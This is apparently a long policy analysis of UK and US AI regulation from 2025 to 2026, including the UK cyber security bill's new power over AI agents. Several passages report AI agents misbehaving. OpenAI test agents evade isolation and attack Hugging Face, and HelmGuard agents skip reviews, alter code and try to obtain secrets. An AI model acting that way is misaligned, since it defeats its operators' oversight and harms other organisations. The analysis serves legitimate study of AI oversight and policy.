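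Combining the subjects in one bill meant that a disagreement over copyright could hold up the measures on frontier safety, even though whether a novelist should be paid for training data has almost no bearing on how AISI should test a model for help with biological weapons. Copyright cannot explain the delay reported in February 2025, when the plan was still a short bill on testing, or why ministers did not return to that bill when the longer one stalled. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes that the May 2026 speech contained no plans for AI regulation or for AI and copyright.

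The growth agenda fits more of the dates. Starmer's government wanted AI investment to help raise economic growth, and binding rules might have deterred some of it. The academics Jirotka and Grieman (2025) attributed the hesitation to a "fear of hobbling a potential cash cow", but they were inferring the motive. The 2026 speech is better evidence of the government's priorities. It included no bill on frontier developers, but it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create legal "sandboxes" where businesses can test innovative products, including AI, while regulators temporarily relax existing rules.

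Changes of minister probably mattered less. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, after both reported delays, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, after the King's Speech. The first change may have helped to prevent the autumn consultation, since a new secretary of state often wants to review inherited plans, but no named source appears to have said that it did. There was also some continuity, because Kanishka Narayan, who became the junior minister for AI in September 2025, stayed responsible for the subject under Burnham.

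Ministers may also have disagreed about what the law should contain. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The shift from a short testing bill to a comprehensive one suggests that this disagreement began earlier. Fear of offending Washington and losing investment probably made the testing bill unattractive, and the copyright dispute then gave ministers a respectable reason to postpone it. It is hard to be more confident because the sources are anonymous.

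### What outside groups prepared

Without a draft, outside groups had to guess the bill's scope, and their guesses differed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, welcomed the 2024 announcement but wanted it to lead to wider legislation, according to Tech Monitor. Holmes cites a later poll by the institute in which 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator. A minister could use that result to argue that a bill would be popular, but it would be little help to an official deciding which models the bill should cover.

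*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was closer to the original plan. It describes the UK's approach since 2022, which was to regulate the uses of AI through existing regulators and leave the technology itself largely alone. It proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. Officials could have used this proposal in a narrow bill or as part of a comprehensive one, because it does not depend on settling copyright.

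Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (November 2025) proposed an interim framework with compulsory risk assessments, including checks for bias and discrimination, for AI in areas such as healthcare, law enforcement and finance. These duties would mostly concern how organisations use AI, so they would have had no obvious place in the short bill of 2024. They would have suited the comprehensive bill better, but when the think tank published the paper, nobody outside government could tell whether that bill was still being written.

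TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* describes a campaign by some parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Holmes went further, writing the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and introducing it in the Lords in November 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell because of the general election before the Commons could consider it. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it fell again when the session ended in 2026.

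The Holmes bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer and let accredited outsiders audit their systems. Anyone training AI would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. The bill was much broader than the government's original plan, but it did not require developers to submit frontier models to AISI before release.

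Holmes's bill was therefore a poor substitute for the missing government text. A researcher could have used its clauses to test ideas about accrediting AI auditors, but not to learn the level of computation at which the government would require a test. The bill's reappearance in March 2025, about a week after the reports of the first delay, also gave little indication of the government's own timetable.

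### The lapsed work on testing and the end of the department

Ministers may still have been working on compulsory testing when no AI bill appeared in May 2026. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that they had been working on plans to require tests before release, and that the work lapsed during Starmer's last months in office. No official statement appears to confirm this. If the report is right, ministers neglected the plans more than they rejected them, and there was no announcement to let outsiders know.

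Narayan's public remarks are at least consistent with the report. According to ITPro, he told Reuters in August that the government would look at regulation if it came to seem a useful way to protect the public. He discussed compulsory testing as a future possibility, although he had been AI minister while, according to the Guardian, colleagues were already working on it.

By then the department responsible for the bill, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), no longer existed. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak had created it in 2023, and Burnham abolished it within days of taking office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, confirmed that AI strategy and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Science and innovation went to an expanded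 business department, and online safety and telecoms went to the culture department. The government's stated reason was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and should sit where they can have the most direct effect.

Privacy Laws and Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reports that Burnham dismissed Kendall and promoted Narayan, who now attends cabinet without being a full member. Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Louise Haigh runs the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds runs the business department. Someone with evidence for a frontier AI bill might therefore need to convince three ministers and officials in two departments, when previously they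 could have started with one.

Experts disagreed about whether the change would help. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's failings. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which may make it easier to get a decision on frontier AI. If DSIT contributed to the delay, losing it may even help.

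Critics of the move mostly object that it will waste time and drive staff away. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls it "a mistake" and argues that Burnham should have given DSIT stronger backing once it had got through the disruption of being set up. Raconteur reports that Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, expects the move to waste valuable time, and that Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Raconteur also cites industry estimates that the work could take six months. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported on 11 September that ministers still had not decided where to put some of DSIT's functions.

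Burnham's abolition of DSIT did limited damage to the bill itself, which Starmer's government had left out of the King's Speech two months earlier. AISI's technical staff and the minister for AI also remained after the change. The more serious loss may be among the officials who had worked on the unpublished versions and knew why each had stalled. An outside group can resend its paper to the Cabinet Office, but it cannot easily recreate that knowledge.

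### Whether waiting was reasonable

The government's main defence is that voluntary cooperation already gets it what a law would. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports Narayan's claim that Britain is the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He told Reuters that his priority was public safety and that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". If AISI can test the models anyway, a legal duty might add little, and it could lead companies that now cooperate to do only the minimum.

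Ministers also argue that existing regulators can deal with AI according to how people use it, and that this leaves companies freer to innovate. They doubt how much a British law could achieve alone. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office rejected a proposed last-resort power to shut down AI models in an emergency. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a government spokesperson said that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing the models elsewhere.

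That is a good argument against relying on an off switch, but a weaker one against compulsory testing, because a test that finds a new method of attack can help British hospitals and banks prepare even if the model goes on sale abroad. Parliament could make tests a condition of offering a model to British customers, and it could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London directly. But an American company could release its model later in Britain, and a testing duty would be hard to enforce on a model the company used only inside its own offices in California.

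The critics reply that access that depends on goodwill can end when the government most needs it. A law firm commentary on Mondaq in September 2026 reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. If so, the decision is a direct example of the problem, though one refusal does not mean the arrangement has collapsed. On 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

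The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same argument in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when AISI judges a model to be more dangerous than the company does. The last problem is probably the most important, because even perfect access would not solve it. AISI can tell a company that its model is unsafe, but it has no power to delay the release.

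The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that the committee wants a bill in the next session and a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to verify companies' safety claims and to delay or prohibit deployment. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for an AI bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, with a second reading due on 13 November. According to commentary on Mondaq, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

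Waiting for evidence that voluntary testing has failed also delays any move to compulsory testing. Holmes recounts a warning from Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole". If ministers decide after a serious incident that they need compulsory testing, they still have to agree its scope, draft a bill and get it through both Houses. Officials may then need months more to write the detailed rules. The government could have shortened that process without committing itself to legislation by publishing a draft bill and consulting on it. Ministers would have had less freedom to stay vague, but companies and researchers could have spent the two years debating actual clauses.

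The next King's Speech will probably be in late 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's commentary. Ministers could introduce a bill before then, but Burnham has so far put more emphasis on an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They include openness about risks and independent checks on developers, which are close to what Kyle had wanted British law to require. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

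## AI powers added to a UK cyber security bill, autumn 2026

On 19 October 2026, after promising a law on frontier AI for more than two years, British ministers asked Parliament to add a new power over AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Commons had already passed the bill, and the Lords had nearly finished examining it. AI agents are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The power mainly lets officials find out what went wrong after an agent causes a cyber incident.

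The bill updates rules from 2018 that require hospitals, power companies and other providers of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Twelve regulators enforce these rules, which cover threats from phishing emails to power cuts, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The bill extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. AI entered the bill through what Howlett calls a spillover window, an opening that ministers had made for a related subject.

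### Attempts before the summer

Campaigners and MPs had noticed this opening nine months earlier. In January 2026 PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent MPs written evidence proposing that the bill cover reports of incidents involving autonomous systems (PauseAI UK, 2026). On 5 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment to the reporting clause (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have added a test of whether an incident involved a type of failure new to the sector and "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". The amendment expressly included failures whose effects had been reduced or prevented, so it would have covered some near misses.

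PauseAI UK had used almost the same pair of adjectives. They appeared again in a written question about "novel failure modes" that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered on 27 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan replied that the bill would make providers report more forms of harmful cyber incident. The repeated adjectives suggest that the campaigners' wording was circulating in Parliament, although everyone who used them could have taken them from a common source.

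In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger measure, an amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, but could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The campaign group ControlAI and 11 MPs, including Conservatives, backed the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. As of 3 June the Commons had not considered it, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

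Two weeks later the bill moved to the Lords. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* dates the Lords version to 17 June. Ministers had carried the bill over from the previous session, so it was in its second session when AI agents became politically urgent.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, the agents found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents.

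The British government showed no sign in July of planning an AI law. When peers asked about one on 16 July, the minister pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill and to AISI's work on understanding models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Over the next two months peers used the cyber bill to press for more:

- Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates. Her note in the UK Parliament list of 21 August explains that she wanted to find out whether the definition already included chatbots and large language models.
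- Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on legal powers for AISI, and the Hugging Face attack was among the reasons.
- Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea of an emergency shutdown, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. The government later chose a much weaker power, and the Cabinet Office rejected a last-resort shutdown that same month.

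Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, reports a widespread view that the Lords added AI agents to the bill because of the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits, but proposals on autonomous systems had been available since January, so the attack probably made ministers more willing to act on an idea they had already heard. By October, they also had another incident in mind. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Narayan was referring to an OpenAI agent's recent breach of the Australian government's defences when he warned that a breach of Britain's own was likely.

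### Two weeks' notice

Narayan gave that speech on 12 October, and measures from the government were published the same day. The government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill and the wider rules to protect essential services from AI risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These risks included loss of control, in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would also work out how to respond to incidents involving agents, because such incidents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

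The government tabled its amendment a week later. By then the bill had been at report stage since at least late September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Report stage is the last main opportunity to amend a bill in the Lords. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise the new clause.

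Outside experts therefore had 14 days between the first official hint and the debate, and only seven once the text was published. They had to find the clause among other proposed changes to the bill, including 64 amendments from ministers and another 48 from Lord Holmes. Responsibility for the bill had also passed from DSIT to the culture department.

Someone who had followed the bill since January could still have been ready. On 12 October the Cabinet Office named loss of control and near misses, both of which campaigners or MPs had already raised, though it did not say what the clause would contain. A researcher who ignored cyber security while waiting for a frontier AI bill would have had almost no time to prepare.

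### How far the clause reaches

Smith argued that the clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on companies that refused. Miller described a narrower power for officials to ask for information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has led to an incident.

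Each had a reason to lean one way, since Smith thought the clause went too far and Miller thought the bill did too little. The phrase Miller quotes is the best guide to when the power applies. It requires an incident that results from a failure of oversight or control. The government could not use such a power to inspect a company merely because it had built a very capable model. This reading also fits the amendment's stated purpose, which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again.

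Smith may still be right about how many companies the clause can affect once an incident has occurred. If an agent escaped its operator's control inside a British power company, investigators would probably want test results from the developer, which would usually be American, and might want to run their own tests. The power can therefore affect a fairly wide range of companies even though it applies only in narrow circumstances.

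Part of Smith's concern was that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. But the bill already included powers over certain critical suppliers before October, so that possibility did not depend on the AI clause.

The trigger is easier to apply when an agent attacks another company's computers on its own initiative, because its operator has clearly lost control of it. The clause probably would not apply if a criminal told an agent to attack a hospital and it obeyed, since the criminal would still control the agent.

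Miller identified a harder case, a business that never monitored its agent at all, and argued that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A court might treat never having oversight as losing it, but the drafters could have avoided the question by covering both. As the clause stands, a company that watched its agents carefully and then lost track of one might be easier to investigate than one that never watched them.

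Ministers plan to consult industry and to follow the clause with secondary legislation, which could settle many practical questions, such as which companies must provide information, what it must include and how quickly they must provide it. The consultation may matter more to researchers than the Lords debate did, because MPs and peers can almost never amend secondary legislation once ministers have laid it before Parliament. No date for the consultation appears to be public.

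### Objections and the minister's replies

The strongest complaint is about scrutiny. Smith asked where the democratic scrutiny was for a clause that would, in her view, let the British state regulate AI for the first time. The Cabinet Office had promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them. This consultation could improve the later rules, but it does not make up for how little time peers had to consider the power itself.

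MPs debated the bill again in late November, after the Lords had added the clause. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had criticised the earlier delay to the frontier AI bill, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Supporters should have been able to give an example of a power they had added so late, though his reply does not prove that the clause is useless, since a minister can forget a briefing.

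It is unclear whether the clause would have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The bill protects services that Britain depends on, and the attack was an American developer's test that went wrong against another AI company. The clause might apply to a similar incident only if it affected a service such as a British hospital or power company.

Onwurah's question also applies to near misses, which companies would report only voluntarily. Miller gave examples involving agents at his own company, HelmGuard. They changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in software that nobody had approved. One tried to obtain secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a person who checked only the beginning and the result could easily have missed them. They would not have triggered the clause because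 none caused an incident.

Near misses matter to researchers because serious incidents are rare. Reports of near misses could show which kinds of agent fail, how often, and which safeguards catch them. If reporting were voluntary, companies that monitor their agents well would probably submit the most reports, which could make their agents look more dangerous than those of companies that monitor nothing.

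A compulsory duty would also have problems, because agents make many harmless mistakes and a loose definition of a near miss would give regulators more reports than they could handle. The government said on 12 October that it would look at how companies could identify and report near misses, so it has not ruled out a duty. Spencer's February amendment was a possible starting point because it covered only kinds of failure that were new to a sector.

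Smith also objected that regulation could slow British access to the best models. She argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs them quickly for cyber defence. As an example, she described a flaw that someone had just found in the widely used programming language PHP with OpenAI's tools. She also cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

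Those figures are much more relevant to a compulsory test before release, which could delay every new model, than to a power to ask questions after an incident. The UK delays also occurred before this clause existed, so other rules or commercial decisions must have caused them.

Parliament was still considering the bill at the end of November. Downing Street was saying then that the government "will pass" it, and ministers planned to table another amendment.

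### The measures ministers did not adopt

The government could have chosen from several stronger proposals, which differ mainly in how early they would let it act:

| Proposal | When it would apply | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's private member's bill | Before anyone builds the system | Prohibit superintelligent AI |
| Commons business committee's report, 18 November | Before release | Let a new regulator check developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment |
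| Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill, May | During an emergency | Let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems |
| Government's clause, 19 October | After an incident | Let the government gather information |

Ministers chose the last of these, although Parliament's rules on scope would probably have allowed something stronger. Peers and MPs had been able to table amendments to the same bill on emergency shutdowns and on powers for AISI. A power to gather information is attractive to a cautious government because it places no burden on companies until something goes wrong and does not require ministers to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

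On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Lord Birt made a similar argument about the cyber security bill. He complained that it covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure, and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding others. The government rejected that model and kept separate regulators for each sector.

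The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report after the Lords had debated the clause, too late to influence its original wording. The committee wanted a separate AI bill in any case. The clause mainly addresses one of the gaps the committee had found in voluntary cooperation, the disclosure of incidents, and helps only after an incident has happened.

Sobel's private member's bill would go furthest, but ministers do not appear to have supported it. Like his amendment in May, it may have helped make the government's clause look moderate, but there is no direct evidence that ministers acted for that reason.

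### 30 November

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed that a cyber attack was the cause. On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs, that the "speed and nature" of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said that payments were continuing and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

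IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was an assessment rather than a completed forensic finding, and that the government had not named the attackers or the tools. The evidence for the wider trend is stronger. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

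The new clause would probably not have applied to the DWP attack, because people who use AI tools to break into a department have not lost control of them. The bill's new rules also exclude government services for now, and the ministers' planned amendment would only commit them to reviewing whether to include those services. The attack therefore strengthened the case for the bill as a whole more than for its AI clause.

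Burnham also read to MPs from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before, according to the date in Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. AISI told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. It said it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement, but it believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

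Some of the evidence behind the warning came from AISI's measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Tasks become a little under three times as long each year if their length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five. These figures measure skill at cyber tasks, so they are better evidence for the warning about the pace of progress than for any prediction about AI building itself.

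The letter is a rare case of technical evidence reaching a prime minister and entering his public argument within about a day. AISI could do this because it had long been measuring the same thing and works within the department closest to him. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had.

Most of what he promised was international. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. His four guardrails are that:

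- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Researchers who work on oversight and incident reporting will then have a specific document to respond to, which British frontier AI legislation has never given them. But G20 agreements are political commitments, and each country would have to decide how to enforce the standards.

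At home, Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. He also pointed to the new cabinet committee on AI and another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services. He did not promise a frontier AI bill. Under the domestic arrangement with developers, 10 Downing Street said, the government asks them to be transparent and offers independent evaluation by AISI.

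The second and third guardrails would therefore remain voluntary for most developers in Britain, even if every G20 member endorsed them. The cyber bill's 24-hour deadline applies only to the services it regulates, and its AI clause can be used only after an incident. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need AI companies' permission to look inside their work, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Ministers would almost certainly need new legislation to impose such a condition.

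## How far these events could have been forecast

Forecasting a policy window means predicting whether a government will decide on a subject, when it will do so, and which order or bill it will use. Preparing for a particular vote requires all three predictions, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives Congress a 60% chance of ever voting on preemption, a 50% chance that any such vote comes within a year, and a 30% chance that a vote within the year uses the defence bill. The probability of a vote on preemption in the next defence bill is then 9%.

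A careful observer could have found the following in public sources before each of the main events:

| Event | One year before | Three months before | One week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, 20 January 2025 | Trump had promised to cancel it on his first day | The promise was in his party's platform, and the election was close | He had won and would take office in seven days |
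| The House moratorium text appears, 11 May 2025 | Congress was arguing over preemption of state privacy laws | Republicans held both chambers and were planning a reconciliation bill | House committees were writing that bill, but none had published an AI clause |
| The Senate removes the moratorium, 1 July 2025 | No clause existed | No clause was public | The parliamentarian had accepted the clause, and Republicans disagreed about it |
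| The King's Speech omits a frontier AI bill, 13 May 2026 | An expected draft had not appeared, and journalists had reported a delay | Peter Kyle had promised a bill for the next session, but no draft had followed | There was still no draft |
| Ministers table the AI clause in the cyber security bill, 19 October 2026 | Ministers had promised a cyber security bill but not introduced it | The bill was in the Lords, and MPs had already proposed AI amendments | The Cabinet Office had said it would "explore" changes to cover AI |

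### The revocation

Donald Trump signalled soon after Biden signed the order that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally in Iowa in December 2023 he promised to cancel it "on Day One", and in July 2024 the Republicans promised in their platform to repeal it. The Washington Times (2024) quoted both pledges a week after the election.

The three questions had almost the same answer here because they all depended on who won the presidential election. If Trump won, he could revoke the order on his own as soon as he took office, and the Constitution fixes that date. Polls in October 2024 showed a nearly even race, so a reasonable forecast three months ahead put the chance of revocation at a little under 50%. After the election, revocation was close to certain.

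A forecaster who ignored the pledge and relied on history would have been far too optimistic about the order's survival. On taking office in 2017, Trump revoked 11 of Barack Obama's orders. Obama had revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009, and Bush had revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in 2001. Each predecessor had signed roughly 275 to 365 orders, so a new president from the other party quickly revoked only about 3% to 7% of them. If the election was even, any one order therefore had a 2% to 4% chance of being revoked. But that rate is low partly because many executive orders are minor, such as those that set up advisory committees, and a new president has little reason to revoke them.

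*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) uses survival analysis to study presidents' revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates how the risk of revocation changes over time and can include orders still in force. In Thrower's theory, that risk depends both on features of an order that are fixed when it is signed and on political conditions that change afterward. An order can therefore look secure under one president and become vulnerable under another, even if its text stays the same.

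By December 2024, Executive Order 14110 had become vulnerable because the incoming president opposed it. Its text had not changed since October 2023.

The study is less useful for estimating the size of the risk. In 1986, Ronald Reagan signed a single order that cancelled more than 360 old ones. Those cancellations make up about 23% of the revocations in the data, and the main results are weaker without them. Most of the cancelled orders were obsolete, so cancelling them has little in common with a new president revoking a rival's policy. In a later article for Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, Thrower called for research on how the executive branch's drafting process affects how long an order lasts.

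Researchers who had forecast the revocation perfectly would still have lacked much of what they needed to know. The platform promised AI development based on free speech and human flourishing, but it gave no indication of whether the US AI Safety Institute would survive or what would happen to NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse.

### The moratorium

The idea of a federal pause on state AI laws predated May 2025. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium on new AI regulation in May 2024. Congress had also set a precedent in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban until making it permanent in 2016.

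The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers digital privacy the closest precedent. States passed privacy laws because Congress had not. Republicans in Congress then pressed for a federal law to override them, but the federal bills failed because of disagreement over preemption. An observer in early 2025 could therefore have expected Republicans to try to preempt state AI laws at some point, but doubted that they would succeed.

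The choice of bill was much harder to foresee. People who knew the Byrd rule well had more reason to expect the clause in a bill other than reconciliation. Outsiders also had little chance of predicting the clause because many members of the majority party had not heard about it. Brett Guthrie, the committee chair who released it, later acknowledged that House members had not "socialized" it among Republicans, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*.

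The situation had reversed by 24 June. The bill was known, and Gold and Curi (2025) reported that Senate majority leader John Thune expected voting to start that Friday and possibly run through the weekend, but it was unclear how the Senate would decide. Vice President Vance had said he did not expect the moratorium to be in the final bill. But the parliamentarian had since let the clause stay, which Bloomberg Law's *Senate Keeps Ban on State AI Rules in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) called a surprise, and Gold and Curi described its future as uncertain because Republicans disagreed.

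### What forecasters thought at the time

The clearest dated estimate comes from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who publish a weekly review of global risks. *Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled* (2025), written around 30 June, gives a 63% chance that some form of moratorium would pass in the budget bill. Individual estimates ranged from 50% to 85%, so none of the forecasters thought defeat was more likely than not. The Senate removed the clause the next day.

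The review does not mention the five-year compromise between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, so it does not show whether that deal changed anyone's estimate. A reader commented, without giving a source, that only 8% to 25% of amendments pass in such voting sessions, but thought that this one had a better chance than most. If that range is about right, past votes also suggested that the clause would survive.

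Several forecasting sites ran questions on the moratorium, but the available prices come from after the vote:

- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) was the busiest, with a volume of about 120,000 units of the site's play money. Its traders argued mainly about the Byrd rule.
- Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) had a volume of about 47,000 units and stood at 1% after the vote.
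- Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June and later showed 3%.
- Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened on 30 June, attracted 19 forecasters and later showed 0.1%.

The prices of 3% and 0.1% came after the Senate had voted 99 to 1, so they are not evidence of foresight. We found no dated price from before the compromise on any of these sites, and no real-money market on the moratorium itself. Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* took $60,589 in bets on a related question, but its rules covered laws that regulate AI, such as limits on training or use, so a ban on state regulation might not have counted.

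The changing text also made it unclear what forecasters were predicting. The creator of the second Manifold market had to decide whether a condition on federal money counted as a moratorium. On 27 June he ruled that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count, but that one of $40 billion per state might. Good Judgment Open avoided this problem by counting a moratorium of any length, including one tied to funding. Two forecasters who agreed about what the Senate would do could therefore have given very different answers on the two sites.

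Experienced observers were also wrong about the last day. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, admits that its writer had criticised AI safety groups on the Monday for losing "every single major policy fight". Blackburn abandoned the compromise that night.

His account of the reversal helps to explain why it was hard to predict. Late on Sunday LawAI, a legal research group, analysed the compromise and found that it might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called her office. It is impossible to tell which mattered most. But one senator's decision changed the outcome, and some of the information that may have influenced her did not exist 48 hours earlier.

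### After the first defeat

Later forecasts of federal preemption were more cautious. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% on 24 November 2025, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defence bill. By 24 March 2026, four days after the White House published its framework, it had fallen to 24%. The fall looks sensible now that the current Congress has only a month left. But the market had only six traders in November and 13 in March, so one person could easily have moved the price.

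About two months before Trump signed Executive Order 14365, an investor's annual report correctly predicted that he would use an executive order against state AI laws. It said the order would ban state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* rates the prediction as partly fulfilled. That is a little generous, because the order threatens states with lawsuits and lost grants but does not ban their AI laws. Still, someone who read the prediction in October would have had reason to watch the White House as well as Congress.

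Base rates for whole bills would have helped less, because Congress often passes the contents of a failed bill inside a larger one. Recent Congresses have enacted only about 2% of introduced bills, which is a reasonable starting point for a bill like the FRONTIER Act. The moratorium, however, was a clause in a bill that became law, so anyone who tracked only separate AI bills would have missed it.

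### The British bill

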